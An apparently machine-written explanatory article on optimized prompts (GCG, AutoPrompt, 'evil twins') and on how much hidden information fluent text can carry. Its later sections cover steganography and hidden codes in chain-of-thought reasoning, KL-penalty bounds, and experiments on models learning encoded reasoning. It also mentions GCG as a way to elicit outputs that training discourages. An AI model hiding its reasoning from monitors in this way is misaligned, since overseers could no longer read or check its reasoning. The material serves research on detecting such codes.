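# Optimized text in ordinary words: when its effect on a model follows from its meaning and when it does not

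## What it means for optimized text to be legible

Optimized text is text that a computer procedure has revised, usually over many small steps, to raise a score. The score tends to measure the text's effect on a language model, such as how probable it makes a certain answer. Much optimized text is gibberish. Some consists of ordinary words that a person can read, but those words may or may not affect the model through their meaning.

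*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) gives a harmless example from a small language model trained on children's stories. One prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." A search program found another prompt that the model continues in much the same way. It begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz" and has nine more words. A reader would know nearly every word but could not guess what sort of story comes next.

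### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A prompt is the text this process starts with. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and affects the output only by changing the probabilities of what follows.

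The vocabularies of most models contain word fragments, scraps of code and characters from many scripts, so a search over all of them tends to return a jumble. To see which words a search would pick, Melamed and colleagues built a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, out of whole words only. Its 46,137 words all come from *TinyStories*, a collection that Eldan and Li (2023) made by asking larger models for stories that a three-year-old would understand, each built around words from a list of about 1,500. The search could return only words from this tokenizer, which is the only reason the "Bee Squeak" prompt has an ordinary vocabulary.

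### Searching for a text and training a writer

An optimizer is any procedure that changes a text, or the model that writes it, to raise a score. A search program edits one string without changing the model's weights. It swaps tokens, checks the score, keeps the best version and repeats. The final string affects the model only through responses the model already had.

Training a writer changes the weights of the model that produces the texts, so the result is a way of writing rather than a single string. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at the AI company Anthropic. The writer receives a list of numbers, the internal state of a language model at some point in a text, and describes it in words. The reader tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone.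 The writer's reward rises as the squared distance between the original and rebuilt numbers shrinks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable by a person or its meaning to be related to the state. A search against a fixed reader can only find quirks that the reader already has, but here the reader learns along with the writer, so the two could in principle settle on a code that neither had at the outset.

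Instead of text, some methods use "soft" prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors that need not correspond to any words. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) describes text prompts as more desirable because people can inspect them more easily and can move them from one model to another. But inspecting a prompt is useful only if it lets a person predict what the prompt will do.

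### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. To compute it, one multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn, then takes the inverse, then takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

perplexity(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The root makes texts of different lengths comparable. Without it, a longer text would nearly always look more surprising than a shorter one.

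*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), another chapter of the textbook, illustrates the formula with a language whose only words are red, green and blue. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 at every position and the other two words 0.1 each. The three-word text "red red blue" then has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064, and its perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.064, which is 2.5. By the same calculation, "green blue green" has a perplexity of 10 and "red red red" has 1.25. A model that gave all three colors equal probability would assign every text a perplexity of 3, so one can think of perplexity as an average number of equally likely options at each step.

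The text with the lowest perplexity can be one word repeated, which would tell a reader almost nothing. Low perplexity is evidence only that a text resembles what the model learned from. Perplexity does reflect word order, which a check on vocabulary alone would miss. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk", which is far more probable than the same words shuffled.

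Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so figures from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare. And because perplexity is an average, it can hide a few very unlikely tokens. For example, if a fifty-token text has a perplexity of 10, appending one token with a model probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 12.5.

### KL divergence between two prompts

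The claim that two prompts make a model continue "in much the same way" needs a number behind it. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and Melamed and colleagues apply it to the continuations that follow each prompt. They let the model write a set of continuations after the original prompt, 100 of them in their main comparison. For each continuation they compute its log-probability after the original prompt and again after the candidate prompt, and they average the difference:

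KL(original ‖ candidate) ≈ average of [log P(continuation | original) − log P(continuation | candidate)]

The exact divergence is zero only when the two prompts lead to identical distributions. It grows as continuations that are likely after the original prompt become unlikely after the candidate.

Suppose only two continuations are possible. After the original prompt, the model gives "played" a probability of 0.8 and "slept" 0.2. After the candidate, it gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Swapping the two prompts gives about 0.22, so their order matters.

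Real continuations run to many tokens, and their divergences are larger. In the children's-story experiments, Melamed and colleagues stopped a search early once the divergence had fallen to 5, and they kept only prompts that ended at 10 or below. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 5 means that the continuations were, on geometric average, about 150 times less probable after the found prompt than after the original. Over a continuation of fifty tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.1 per token.

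The original prompt's log-probabilities stay the same throughout the search, so minimizing the divergence amounts to making the sampled continuations as probable as possible under the candidate prompt. The calculation doesn't compare the two prompts' meaning or wording, so the program would accept a candidate with the opposite meaning if the continuations matched.

### Function and meaning

We therefore distinguish a text's function from its meaning. Its function is what it does to the model that reads it, measured by the change in that model's outputs or internal state. Its meaning is what a competent human reader would take it to say. We specify a competent reader because a page of chemical notation has a meaning even if most people cannot follow it.

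Readable text is text in ordinary words or fluent sentences, whatever its function. Legible text is readable text whose function follows from its meaning. If someone puts "Please answer in French" in front of a question and the model answers in French, that sentence is legible. Suppose a fluent paragraph about pruning roses had the same effect. A person checking it would find nothing wrong, but it would be readable without being legible, because the switch to French would come from something in the wording other than its meaning. Such a paragraph contains a hidden signal, which is information that a text passes to a model and that a human reader would not find in the text's meaning. An optimizer that only compares scores can produce a hidden signal without anyone intending it.

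The phrase "follows from" in the definition is imprecise. One workable reading is that a person who understood the text could predict its effect, and that another text with the same meaning would have roughly the same effect. A text can meet both conditions to different degrees. Rewording can shift a model's probabilities even when a person wrote the prompt, so a small change in effect after rewording is, by itself, only weak evidence that a text is not legible. A text can also be mostly legible but carry further information, as when a truthful summary passes information to the model through its choice of synonyms.

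### How researchers keep an optimizer to words

The crudest method is to limit the vocabulary. A whole-word tokenizer does this by design, but researchers can also block some of the tokens in an existing tokenizer. In their 2023 paper, Melamed and colleagues ran the tokenizer of Llama, a family of open models, over a body of English text and blocked every token that did not appear, about 15,000 out of 32,000. Such a rule applies to each token separately and does not restrict their order, so it allows "Bee Squeak".

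A fluency penalty acts on the whole sequence. It is a term in the optimizer's objective that lowers the score of text a language model finds unlikely, so that the optimizer maximizes something like

log P(target | prompt) + γ × log P(prompt)

where γ sets how much of the effect the optimizer will give up for fluency. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, derive the same expression, with γ equal to 1, from Bayes' rule. If one asks which prompt probably led to a given answer, it matters how probable the prompt makes the answer, and it also matters how probable the prompt was in the first place. Plain search leaves out the prompt's own probability and so treats every string as equally plausible beforehand. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different strings of ten tokens, and people would write hardly any of them. On this account it is no great surprise that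 plain search returns what Nando Tezoh and colleagues call pseudoprompts, unintelligible strings that still make the answer highly probable.

A KL penalty serves the same purpose when researchers train a writer. They subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the writer's output distribution and that of a reference model, typically the writer as it was before this training began. This is a narrower condition than fluency, because the text must be likely as the reference model's response to the same input, not just likely in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a KL penalty, and before they introduce the reward, their two models are trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the purpose. The writer therefore starts from English prose, and the penalty discourages it from moving away. Unlike blocking a token, though, a finite penalty doesn't rule anything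 out, since a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

Researchers can also let a language model propose the candidates. Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained a model to generate a question from an answer, and they use its output as the starting prompt. Their program then repeatedly picks a random position and replaces, inserts or deletes a word there. New words come from a language model's predictions for that position, so few candidates are gibberish. A standard sampling rule, Metropolis–Hastings, accepts or rejects each edit based on the probability of the answer and the fluency of the prompt. A simpler method is to ask a chat model for an entire prompt. Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the sampled continuations, asked it for a prompt that could have produced them, and in some runs started a token search from its suggestion.

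All of these methods act on the form of a text, and none includes a term for meaning. Selecting for form could still plausibly select for meaning too, because language models learn from human writing, in which requests and descriptions mostly work through what they mean. Among the fluent texts that produce some effect, the ones that plainly ask for it might therefore be the easiest to find. But there are so many fluent texts that one may score slightly higher than the best plain request because of an accidental feature, and the optimizer would then choose it.

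Which of these constraints, if any, makes a text's effect follow from its meaning? To tell whether a finished text's effect does, an observer has to experiment on the model as well as read the text, for instance by changing the text and measuring what the model then does. Reading alone is not enough, because a hidden signal is by definition one that a human reader does not find.

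## How much hidden information fluent text can hold

A text can carry information, hidden or open, only if its writer could have written something else. A fluency penalty reduces the number of alternatives by an amount we can roughly calculate. We measure information in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, a choice among four carries two, and a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N.

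### Counting the fluent texts

Suppose an optimizer may return any string of n tokens with a perplexity of at most P. It follows from the definition of perplexity that each of these strings has a probability of at least P⁻ⁿ. The probabilities of all n-token strings add up to 1, so no more than Pⁿ strings can have a probability that high. A choice among them therefore carries at most

log₂(Pⁿ) = n log₂ P bits

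If an optimizer can pick any twenty words from a list of 10,000, its choice carries up to 266 bits. If it must return twenty tokens with a perplexity of at most 20, the limit falls to about 86 bits, which still allows about 10²⁶ different texts. Length affects the limit more than fluency does, because doubling the length doubles the limit, while halving the permitted perplexity removes only one bit per token. A 300-token text with a perplexity of 10 could carry almost 1,000 bits.

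The true number of texts is usually smaller than Pⁿ. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-color language, where "red" has a probability of 0.8 and the other two colors 0.1 each, the formula gives a maximum of 15 three-word texts with a perplexity of 2.5 or less. Only seven qualify: "red red red" and the six texts with two reds and one other color. The formula overcounts because it assigns every text the lowest permitted probability, while "red red red" is eight times as likely as that.

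### Why an optimizer may not get near the limit

The count of fluent texts includes texts on unrelated subjects. If a text also has to give a particular weather forecast, a writer can hide information only in the choice of wording. With a thousand acceptable wordings, that choice carries about ten bits, however many other fluent texts exist.

The reading model also has to respond differently to different wordings, because an optimizer gains nothing by choosing between two that have the same effect on the model.

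Using this capacity also requires finding the right text. If a program samples 1,000 texts and keeps the best one, its choice carries at most ten bits of information. To use all 86 bits this way, it would need to sample about 10²⁶ texts. A search that improves a text token by token can use many more bits with the same number of trials, but only if the intermediate versions score better than the ones before them.

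The room for choice also varies widely within a text. Entropy measures how open the choice is at one position. It is the average of −log p over the tokens a model might produce there, and it is zero if only one token is possible. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for more than a million tokens that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 (about one bit, if the logarithms are natural) at only 20%. The nearly fixed tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas, while the open ones tended to be words such as "however", "thus", "because", "since" and "suppose". Even the open positions are not all free for hidden use, because replacing "thus" with "however" would change the argument, though replacing "because" with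 "since" might not.

Language models have so far used little of this capacity on their own. *NEST* (2026) reports that frontier models in early 2026 managed only the simplest forms of hidden reasoning, in toy counting tasks, though this ability was improving. *StegoBench* covers 18 known methods of hiding information in text and reports that training on examples teaches models the methods that consist of local token choices.

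### Cachin's definition of secure steganography

Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks as if it carries none. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, first presented in 1998, defined its security with KL divergence. Alice sends Bob a text while Eve watches. The text is either ordinary or contains something that Alice has hidden with a key she shares with Bob. Eve knows how probable every text is in each case but does not know the key, and she has to decide which case she is looking at. The system is ε-secure if

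KL(ordinary text ‖ message-bearing text) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, in which case Eve can do no better than guess.

For other values, Cachin derives a limit that holds whatever test Eve uses. If she never accuses Alice wrongly, she misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), where ε is the divergence in bits. With ε = 1 she misses at least half of hidden messages, and with ε = 0.1 at least 93%. The divergences of independent messages add up, so after a hundred messages at 0.1 bits each, Alice's guaranteed chance of escaping notice is only 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

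The definition limits detection and puts no direct limit on how much Alice can hide. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) explains that, even with perfect security, she can hide up to the entropy of the ordinary text on average. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports reaching 99.98% of that limit with the older model GPT-2, at 5.93 bits per token. Norelli and Bronstein (2026) showed in *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length* that language models can hide a full text inside another coherent text of equal length. The counting argument helps explain why the lengths can match, since a text of n tokens with perplexity P takes about n log₂ P bits to specify, which is also the most that a second text of the same length and perplexity could carry.

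People designed these systems to hide messages, so the systems are evidence of how much hidden information text can hold, but not of what an optimizer would happen to find.

Cachin's definition depends on what counts as ordinary. In Cachin's example, encrypted bits look exactly like random ones, so if Alice normally sent random bits, she could send encrypted messages with perfect security. But no prison warden would let her send random or encrypted bits. The definition is also much stricter than the definition of a hidden signal. For example, Eve would flag the "Bee Squeak" prompt immediately, even without knowing what it does.

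### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty does limit the amount of information, provided that the reference model does not see the secret. Here a "secret" is anything the writer knows and the text might pass on. The mutual information between a secret and a text is the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret that comes from seeing the text. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give a standard identity, which in this setting reads:

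information = average KL(texts for one secret ‖ reference) − KL(texts for all secrets mixed ‖ reference)

The average is over the possible secrets. A KL divergence is never negative, so the information cannot exceed the first term, which is the quantity being penalized. The second term compares message-bearing text with ordinary text, as Cachin does, but with the two distributions in the opposite order.

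Suppose the reference model uses two equivalent phrases equally often, and the writer chooses between them with a coin toss that only the writer sees. Given the result, the writer uses one phrase with certainty, while the reference model would use it half the time, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This is exactly one bit, the result of the toss. Over many tosses the writer uses both phrases equally often, so the second term is zero and Eve has nothing to detect. The text can therefore be perfectly secure in Cachin's sense and still incur a KL penalty.

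Suppose, more realistically, that a trained writer has an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token and writes texts of 300 tokens. The total is 15 nats per text, so each text carries at most about 22 bits about the secret, far below the 1,000 bits that a perplexity limit of 10 would allow. But 22 bits are enough to single out one of about three million possibilities, and the answer to a four-option exam question takes only two. A KL penalty of ordinary size may thus rule out long hidden messages while still allowing short ones.

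The 22 bits include whatever the text states openly. They are also an upper limit, because some of the divergence may come from changes unrelated to the secret, such as a general shift toward shorter sentences. The limit applies to text sampled from the writer's probabilities. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) shows that a very small divergence can change which token ranks first, so the limit does not cover text made by always taking the top token.

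### When the reference also sees the secret

In the training of language models, the reference usually sees everything that the writer sees. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on training language models, gives the standard form:

reward − λ × KL(writer's text given the prompt ‖ reference's text given the prompt)

The bound above does not hold if the secret is in the prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions the user's age and the reference model writes differently to older people. A writer identical to the reference has a divergence of zero, yet its text reveals something about the user's age. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' penalty on trained descriptions has the same limitation, since their reference responds to the same internal state as the writer.

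One can still derive a bound, but it has an extra term:

information ≤ average KL(writer given secret ‖ reference given secret) + average of log [reference(text | secret) / reference(text)]

Here reference(text) is the text's probability under the reference, averaged over all secrets, and the second average is over the texts that the writer produces. This second term is large if the reference would produce the writer's texts mainly for that particular secret. The penalty does not include this term. It limits how far the writer departs from the way the reference itself handles the secret, including any leaks the reference already had.

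A designer can restore the original bound by withholding the secret from the reference. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) did this with agents that moved through mazes or controlled simulated bodies, withholding inputs such as the location of the goal. They show that the average divergence then limits how much the agent's actions depend on the withheld inputs. The divergence does not limit how much the actions depend on inputs that the reference receives. In a language model, the penalty would also apply to open, legitimate uses of the withheld information, such as answering a question about it.

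Many developers have stopped using the penalty. Lambert notes that the 2026 training recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models leave it out. He also notes that in a recipe he helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the divergence small, but researchers can still measure the divergence after training and use it to calculate the bound.

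### Does a KL penalty prevent hidden codes?

In 2022, Ray started an argument about this with the post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Ray imagined a model that is given a useful clue at the first step and loses access to it later. Incidental choices of wording are random at first, but some will happen to correlate with the clue and help later steps, and training reinforces the chains that end in success. Ray argued that a KL penalty would push such correlations into the "null space" of language, the many ways of saying the same thing, where the penalty would not register them.

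A commenter objected that the KL penalty applies even when the trained model is only choosing between phrases that mean much the same thing. If the reference model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack", and the trained model always writes the former, it still incurs the penalty. Ray accepted that any change in the distribution affects the divergence, and narrowed the claim. Ray replied that hiding information adds the least divergence where the reference model already gives several options similar probabilities, and that this divergence would be hard to tell apart from the divergence that comes with learning the task.

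Hiding one full bit in the choice between two wordings incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats if the reference model gives them equal probability. If the reference model gives one wording a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, a writer that uses each half the time to carry one bit incurs an average penalty of about 2.3 nats.

The penalty does not rule out hidden information either. The best possible writer multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose λ is 0.1, the reference is evenly split between two phrases, and using the one that matches the clue raises the expected reward by 0.1. The best writer will then use the matching phrase about 73% of the time, which carries 0.16 bits. A larger λ would reduce this amount, but never to zero. This assumes that the later steps already respond to the choice of phrase, which they may not do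 early in training.

The commenter also doubted that a code would end up in odd wording. Language models predict grammar with much more certainty than ideas, so changing what the text says should incur a smaller KL penalty than changing its grammar. Wang and colleagues' measurements partly support this, since the high-entropy positions in their model's reasoning were mostly words that steer the argument. The commenter suggested looking at where the trained model's predictions differ from the reference model's, and perhaps penalizing changes in punctuation and synonyms more heavily. Ray answered that training changes all the predictions to some degree, so a difference alone would not reveal a code. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to solve problems, with no KL penalty, the entropy changed mainly at positions where it was already high. Ordinary learning therefore changes the same positions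 that a code with a low KL penalty would use.

Another commenter asked why a model would hide a useful fact when it could just write it down. I find this the most persuasive objection for cases where nothing penalizes openness, and *Some negative steganography results* (Roger, 2023) gives it some experimental support. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 answered requests from users said to be under or over 40, and training favored answers from which a classifier could tell the age group. When the experimenters allowed obvious hints, the model used them and the classifier's accuracy passed 70%. Accuracy never rose significantly above chance once they filtered out such hints.

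In the other experiment, Roger tried to teach GPT-2 Large to convey one of two colors through the wording of a film review, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The model did not learn to convey even this single bit, and lowering the KL penalty did not help, so the penalty was probably not the main obstacle. These were quick experiments with 2023 models, and a commenter pointed out that they lacked a comparison run in which hidden communication succeeded. Roger later added a note about positive results from similar setups. In 2025, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reported that a small model learned encoded reasoning when the reward favored it, but that it was difficult to get the model to discover it during training.

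## Prompts found by searching over tokens

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 320,000 ways to change one token in a ten-token prompt. Running a model on all of them to choose a single swap would be slow, so search programs estimate the effect of most swaps and run the model on only a few. The estimation method comes from research on fooling text classifiers.

### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

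*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) searches for the single-letter change that would most mislead a network that sorts news stories by topic. The network turns each letter into numbers, and its loss measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss gives a slope for each number, which is how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. HotFlip estimates how much a swap would raise the loss by subtracting the slope for the current letter from the slope for its replacement. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for every possible swap.

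They also applied the method to whole words in film reviews, with rules to preserve the meaning. Each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it on a measure of word similarity. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's output on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Unlike a fluency penalty, these rules take meaning into account, and they allowed few substitutions.

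*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate to write prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a blank in a text. A program added the same few "trigger" tokens and then a blank after every film review, and searched for the triggers that made the right sort of word most probable in the blank. The best triggers for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, the model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the researchers' own prompt, "this movie was" followed by a blank.

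The gibberish may not explain all of AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written prompt. The hand-written prompt had the model choose between "terrible" and "fantastic", while AutoPrompt also picked its own answer words, and using three answer words per class instead of one raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points. AutoPrompt also needs many labeled examples. When Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave it only 16 per class in *RLPROMPT*, its accuracy on film reviews was 75.0%, below the 82.8% of a hand-written prompt.

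AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist the tokens that it estimates will work best at one position, then runs the model on each and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 as a way to get chat models to produce output that their training discourages. GCG makes a shortlist for every position and tests a random sample drawn from all the shortlists.

### One step of the search

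Take a harmless task, matching the continuations of "Describe the star formation process." The loss is the negative log-probability of a set of continuations sampled after that prompt, so a lower loss means a closer match. The program starts with ten arbitrary tokens and repeats four operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each of the ten positions.
2. It estimates the effect of every possible replacement and shortlists the best ones for each position.
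3. It draws a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each resulting prompt.
4. It adopts the prompt with the lowest loss.

To see how an estimate can go wrong, suppose each token is a point with only two coordinates. The third token is currently "table", at (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (0.5, −2). Replacing it with "star", at (0.8, 0.9), moves the point by (−0.2, 0.9), so the estimated change in the loss is −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.9. For "goat", at (0, 0.1), the estimate is −0.7. Both tokens are put on the shortlist. The program then runs the model with each one and finds that "star" lowers the loss by 0.4 and "goat" by 0.9, so "goat" goes into the prompt. The estimates were wrong because estimates from a gradient are accurate only for small movements, and replacing a token is a large one.

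Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, shortlisted 256 tokens for each of ten positions and tested 256 random swaps per round for up to 50 rounds. The search therefore tried at most 12,800 swaps, far fewer than the number of possible prompts. But choosing the best of 256 candidates can provide up to eight bits of information, so 50 rounds can provide up to 400. Specifying ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 156 bits, so 50 rounds are in principle enough to determine the entire prompt.

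### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues ran GCG on 100 instructions from the public Alpaca collection, using the chat model Vicuna-7B. An "evil twin" is a prompt that works much like the original but that people cannot understand. For one prompt about star formation, GPT-4 read the continuations and reconstructed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which is closer to the original, with a divergence of 4.4.

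Over all 100 instructions, searches that started from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4, with a closer match on 54%. Searches that started from one of GPT-4's suggestions beat GPT-4 on about 92%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which could not test its guesses on Vicuna, while GCG tested a great many.

KL divergence also counts differences that a reader might think minor. GPT-4's prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is close in meaning to the original, "Name two ways to aerate soil", but its divergence is 19.4, perhaps because it leads to longer answers with a different layout. The evil twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", has a divergence of 3.7. It includes the number from the original, since "két" is Hungarian for "two", while GPT-4's prompt leaves the number out.

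The search can find such translations even when it starts from arbitrary tokens, as it did for "When were atomic weapons first used?" The resulting string includes "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and most of a Russian verb for "use". So some of what looks like noise to an English reader is an ordinary word in another language.

Melamed and colleagues then tried two ways of making the prompts more readable, and neither improved the match. With a fluency penalty, the search did worse than plain GCG on 70% of the instructions. Limiting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in English text made no statistically significant difference. A restriction can't improve the best possible match, because it only removes candidates, but it could have helped an imperfect search by leaving fewer bad options. The penalty was also too weak to produce fluent prose. One penalized prompt is a run of fragments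 followed by "when atomic weapons född used" ("född" is Swedish for "born"). When they varied the penalty's weight, they found a trade-off between how probable the prompt was and how well it matched.

Deng and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they required fluent prompts with a different optimizer. Their method, RLPrompt, trains a small network to write prompts of a few tokens and rewards it for how well another model does a task with them. One task was to rewrite customer reviews in the opposite tone while keeping their content. A typical prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Restricting the network to fluent prompts reduced their average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for keeping the content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. One of the fluent prompts was "I love my life (", which conveys a cheerful mood but contains no instruction to keep the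 review's content.

### Shuffling and replacing tokens

If a prompt works as a sentence, the order of its words should matter. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each natural prompt and its evil twin, and compared how much the continuations changed. In the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, shuffling nearly always affected the natural prompt more. The same was true of Microsoft's Phi-2 and, less consistently, of Google's Gemma. In Mistral-7B the evil twin was usually more sensitive, and in Vicuna the results were closer to even.

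They also expected a few recognizable words to produce most of the effect and the rest to have little or no effect. They replaced the tokens in the first six positions, one at a time, with the marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the continuations more for evil twins than for natural prompts, which contradicts their hypothesis. However, the marker is itself unusual in a prompt, so some of the change may come from adding it rather than from losing the original token.

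### A search limited to whole words

Fragments such as "efect" are hard to classify as words or noise. In *Demystifying optimized prompts*, Melamed and colleagues avoided them by using the whole-word vocabulary and the small model trained on children's stories from the "Bee Squeak" example. They ran 5,000 searches and kept the 2,043 resulting prompts that matched their originals closely enough.

They gave each token an influence score, the KL divergence between the prompt and the same prompt with that token removed. In the original sentence about Tom, the period scores 14.80, "Tom" 7.65 and "played" 2.13. The "Bee Squeak" prompt ends with "Tom least care Or raking pinched waved glanced dancers" and a period. Its three highest scores are 16.23 for the period, 2.75 for "Bee" and 0.74 for "dancers". Removing "Tom" from this prompt changes less than removing "dancers" does, even though "Tom"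 is the one name that both prompts share.

Scores of this kind can understate a word's importance if other words give the same cue. Another prompt in the study stands in for a sentence about a boy who proudly shows people a picture. It includes "display", "colours", "page" and "show", none of which has a score above 0.70. Any one of them may be dispensable because the others remain. Ruling this out would require removing them together.

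Punctuation was the most common type among the most influential tokens, and nouns were the most common at most other ranks. Natural prompts showed the same pattern. The final period matters so much partly because the model computes its next word from the last position. Without a period, it may continue the prompt's last sentence instead of starting a new one.

Optimized prompts differed from natural ones in their choice of words. They used their different words more evenly, as measured by normalized entropy, which is 1 if a collection of texts uses all its different words equally often and lower if a few words dominate. It was 0.90 for the optimized prompts and 0.71 for the originals. In Pythia-1.4B, whose ordinary tokenizer includes word fragments, the figures were 0.93 and 0.80. The optimized prompts also relied more on words that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest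 that the model has learned less about such words, which might give them a stronger signal during the search.

Most words in any large vocabulary are rare, and GCG has no preference for common ones, so it would return many rare words even if rarity didn't help. The word frequencies alone therefore don't show that rare words are especially effective.

### What the prompts do inside the model

In the same study, Melamed and colleagues looked for differences in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. At every layer, they ranked the activations at the last token by how much their averages differed between natural and optimized prompts. They then trained simple classifiers called sparse probes on the few highest-ranked activations. The probes told the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy. Probes trained the same way performed close to chance at telling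 natural prompts from other natural prompts or, more surprisingly, from random strings. So the probes that distinguished optimized prompts were probably not just detecting nonsense.

Melamed and colleagues set to zero the activations that ranked highest for distinguishing optimized prompts from natural ones, then measured how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. This changed more of those tokens than zeroing random activations did, but in most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about equally. If optimized prompts worked through a separate channel, they should have been affected more than natural prompts. The activations that distinguish them are evidently also useful for processing ordinary text.

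They also converted each layer's output into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for each pair of prompts. In the versions of the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged again in the last few. Some agreement at the end was guaranteed because they had kept only prompts with a similar effect. The divergence in the middle is more informative because it suggests that the model can reach a similar output through different intermediate steps.

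### Noise or keywords?

One interpretation of these results is that optimized prompts act on the model as noise rather than language, and that this noise happens to push its activations in a useful direction, perhaps through tokens it rarely met in training. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for this. Kervadec and colleagues gave two models from Meta's OPT family prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. In the larger model, AutoPrompt's prompts retrieved the right answer 46% of the time and human prompts 29%, even though the AutoPrompt prompts had an average perplexity of about 30,000, against 400 for the human ones. The researchers also measured how far two prompts activate the same units, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33 to 66, but human and machine-made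 prompts overlapped by no more than 26. They suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

This would explain the high perplexities, the success of the probes and the influence of "Bee". But a list of keywords might also activate different units from a sentence, so different processing does not have to mean meaningless input. One of the study's examples, a prompt for finding a place's continent, begins with "Antarctica", a strong hint about the kind of answer required. Similarly, *AutoPrompt* searched for a prompt to find which position an athlete plays and produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". This is ungrammatical, but it is recognizably about sports and arguably more specific than the human prompt, which asks what position someone "plays in".

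On the other reading, optimized prompts are usable keywords surrounded by filler. Rakotonirina and colleagues made 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each of which led the model to write one exact continuation. They then deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same, which shortened 73% of the prompts. The deleted tokens were disproportionately digits, punctuation, bits of code and unusual characters. They were probably there because GCG fixes the length of the prompt in advance and has to fill every slot.

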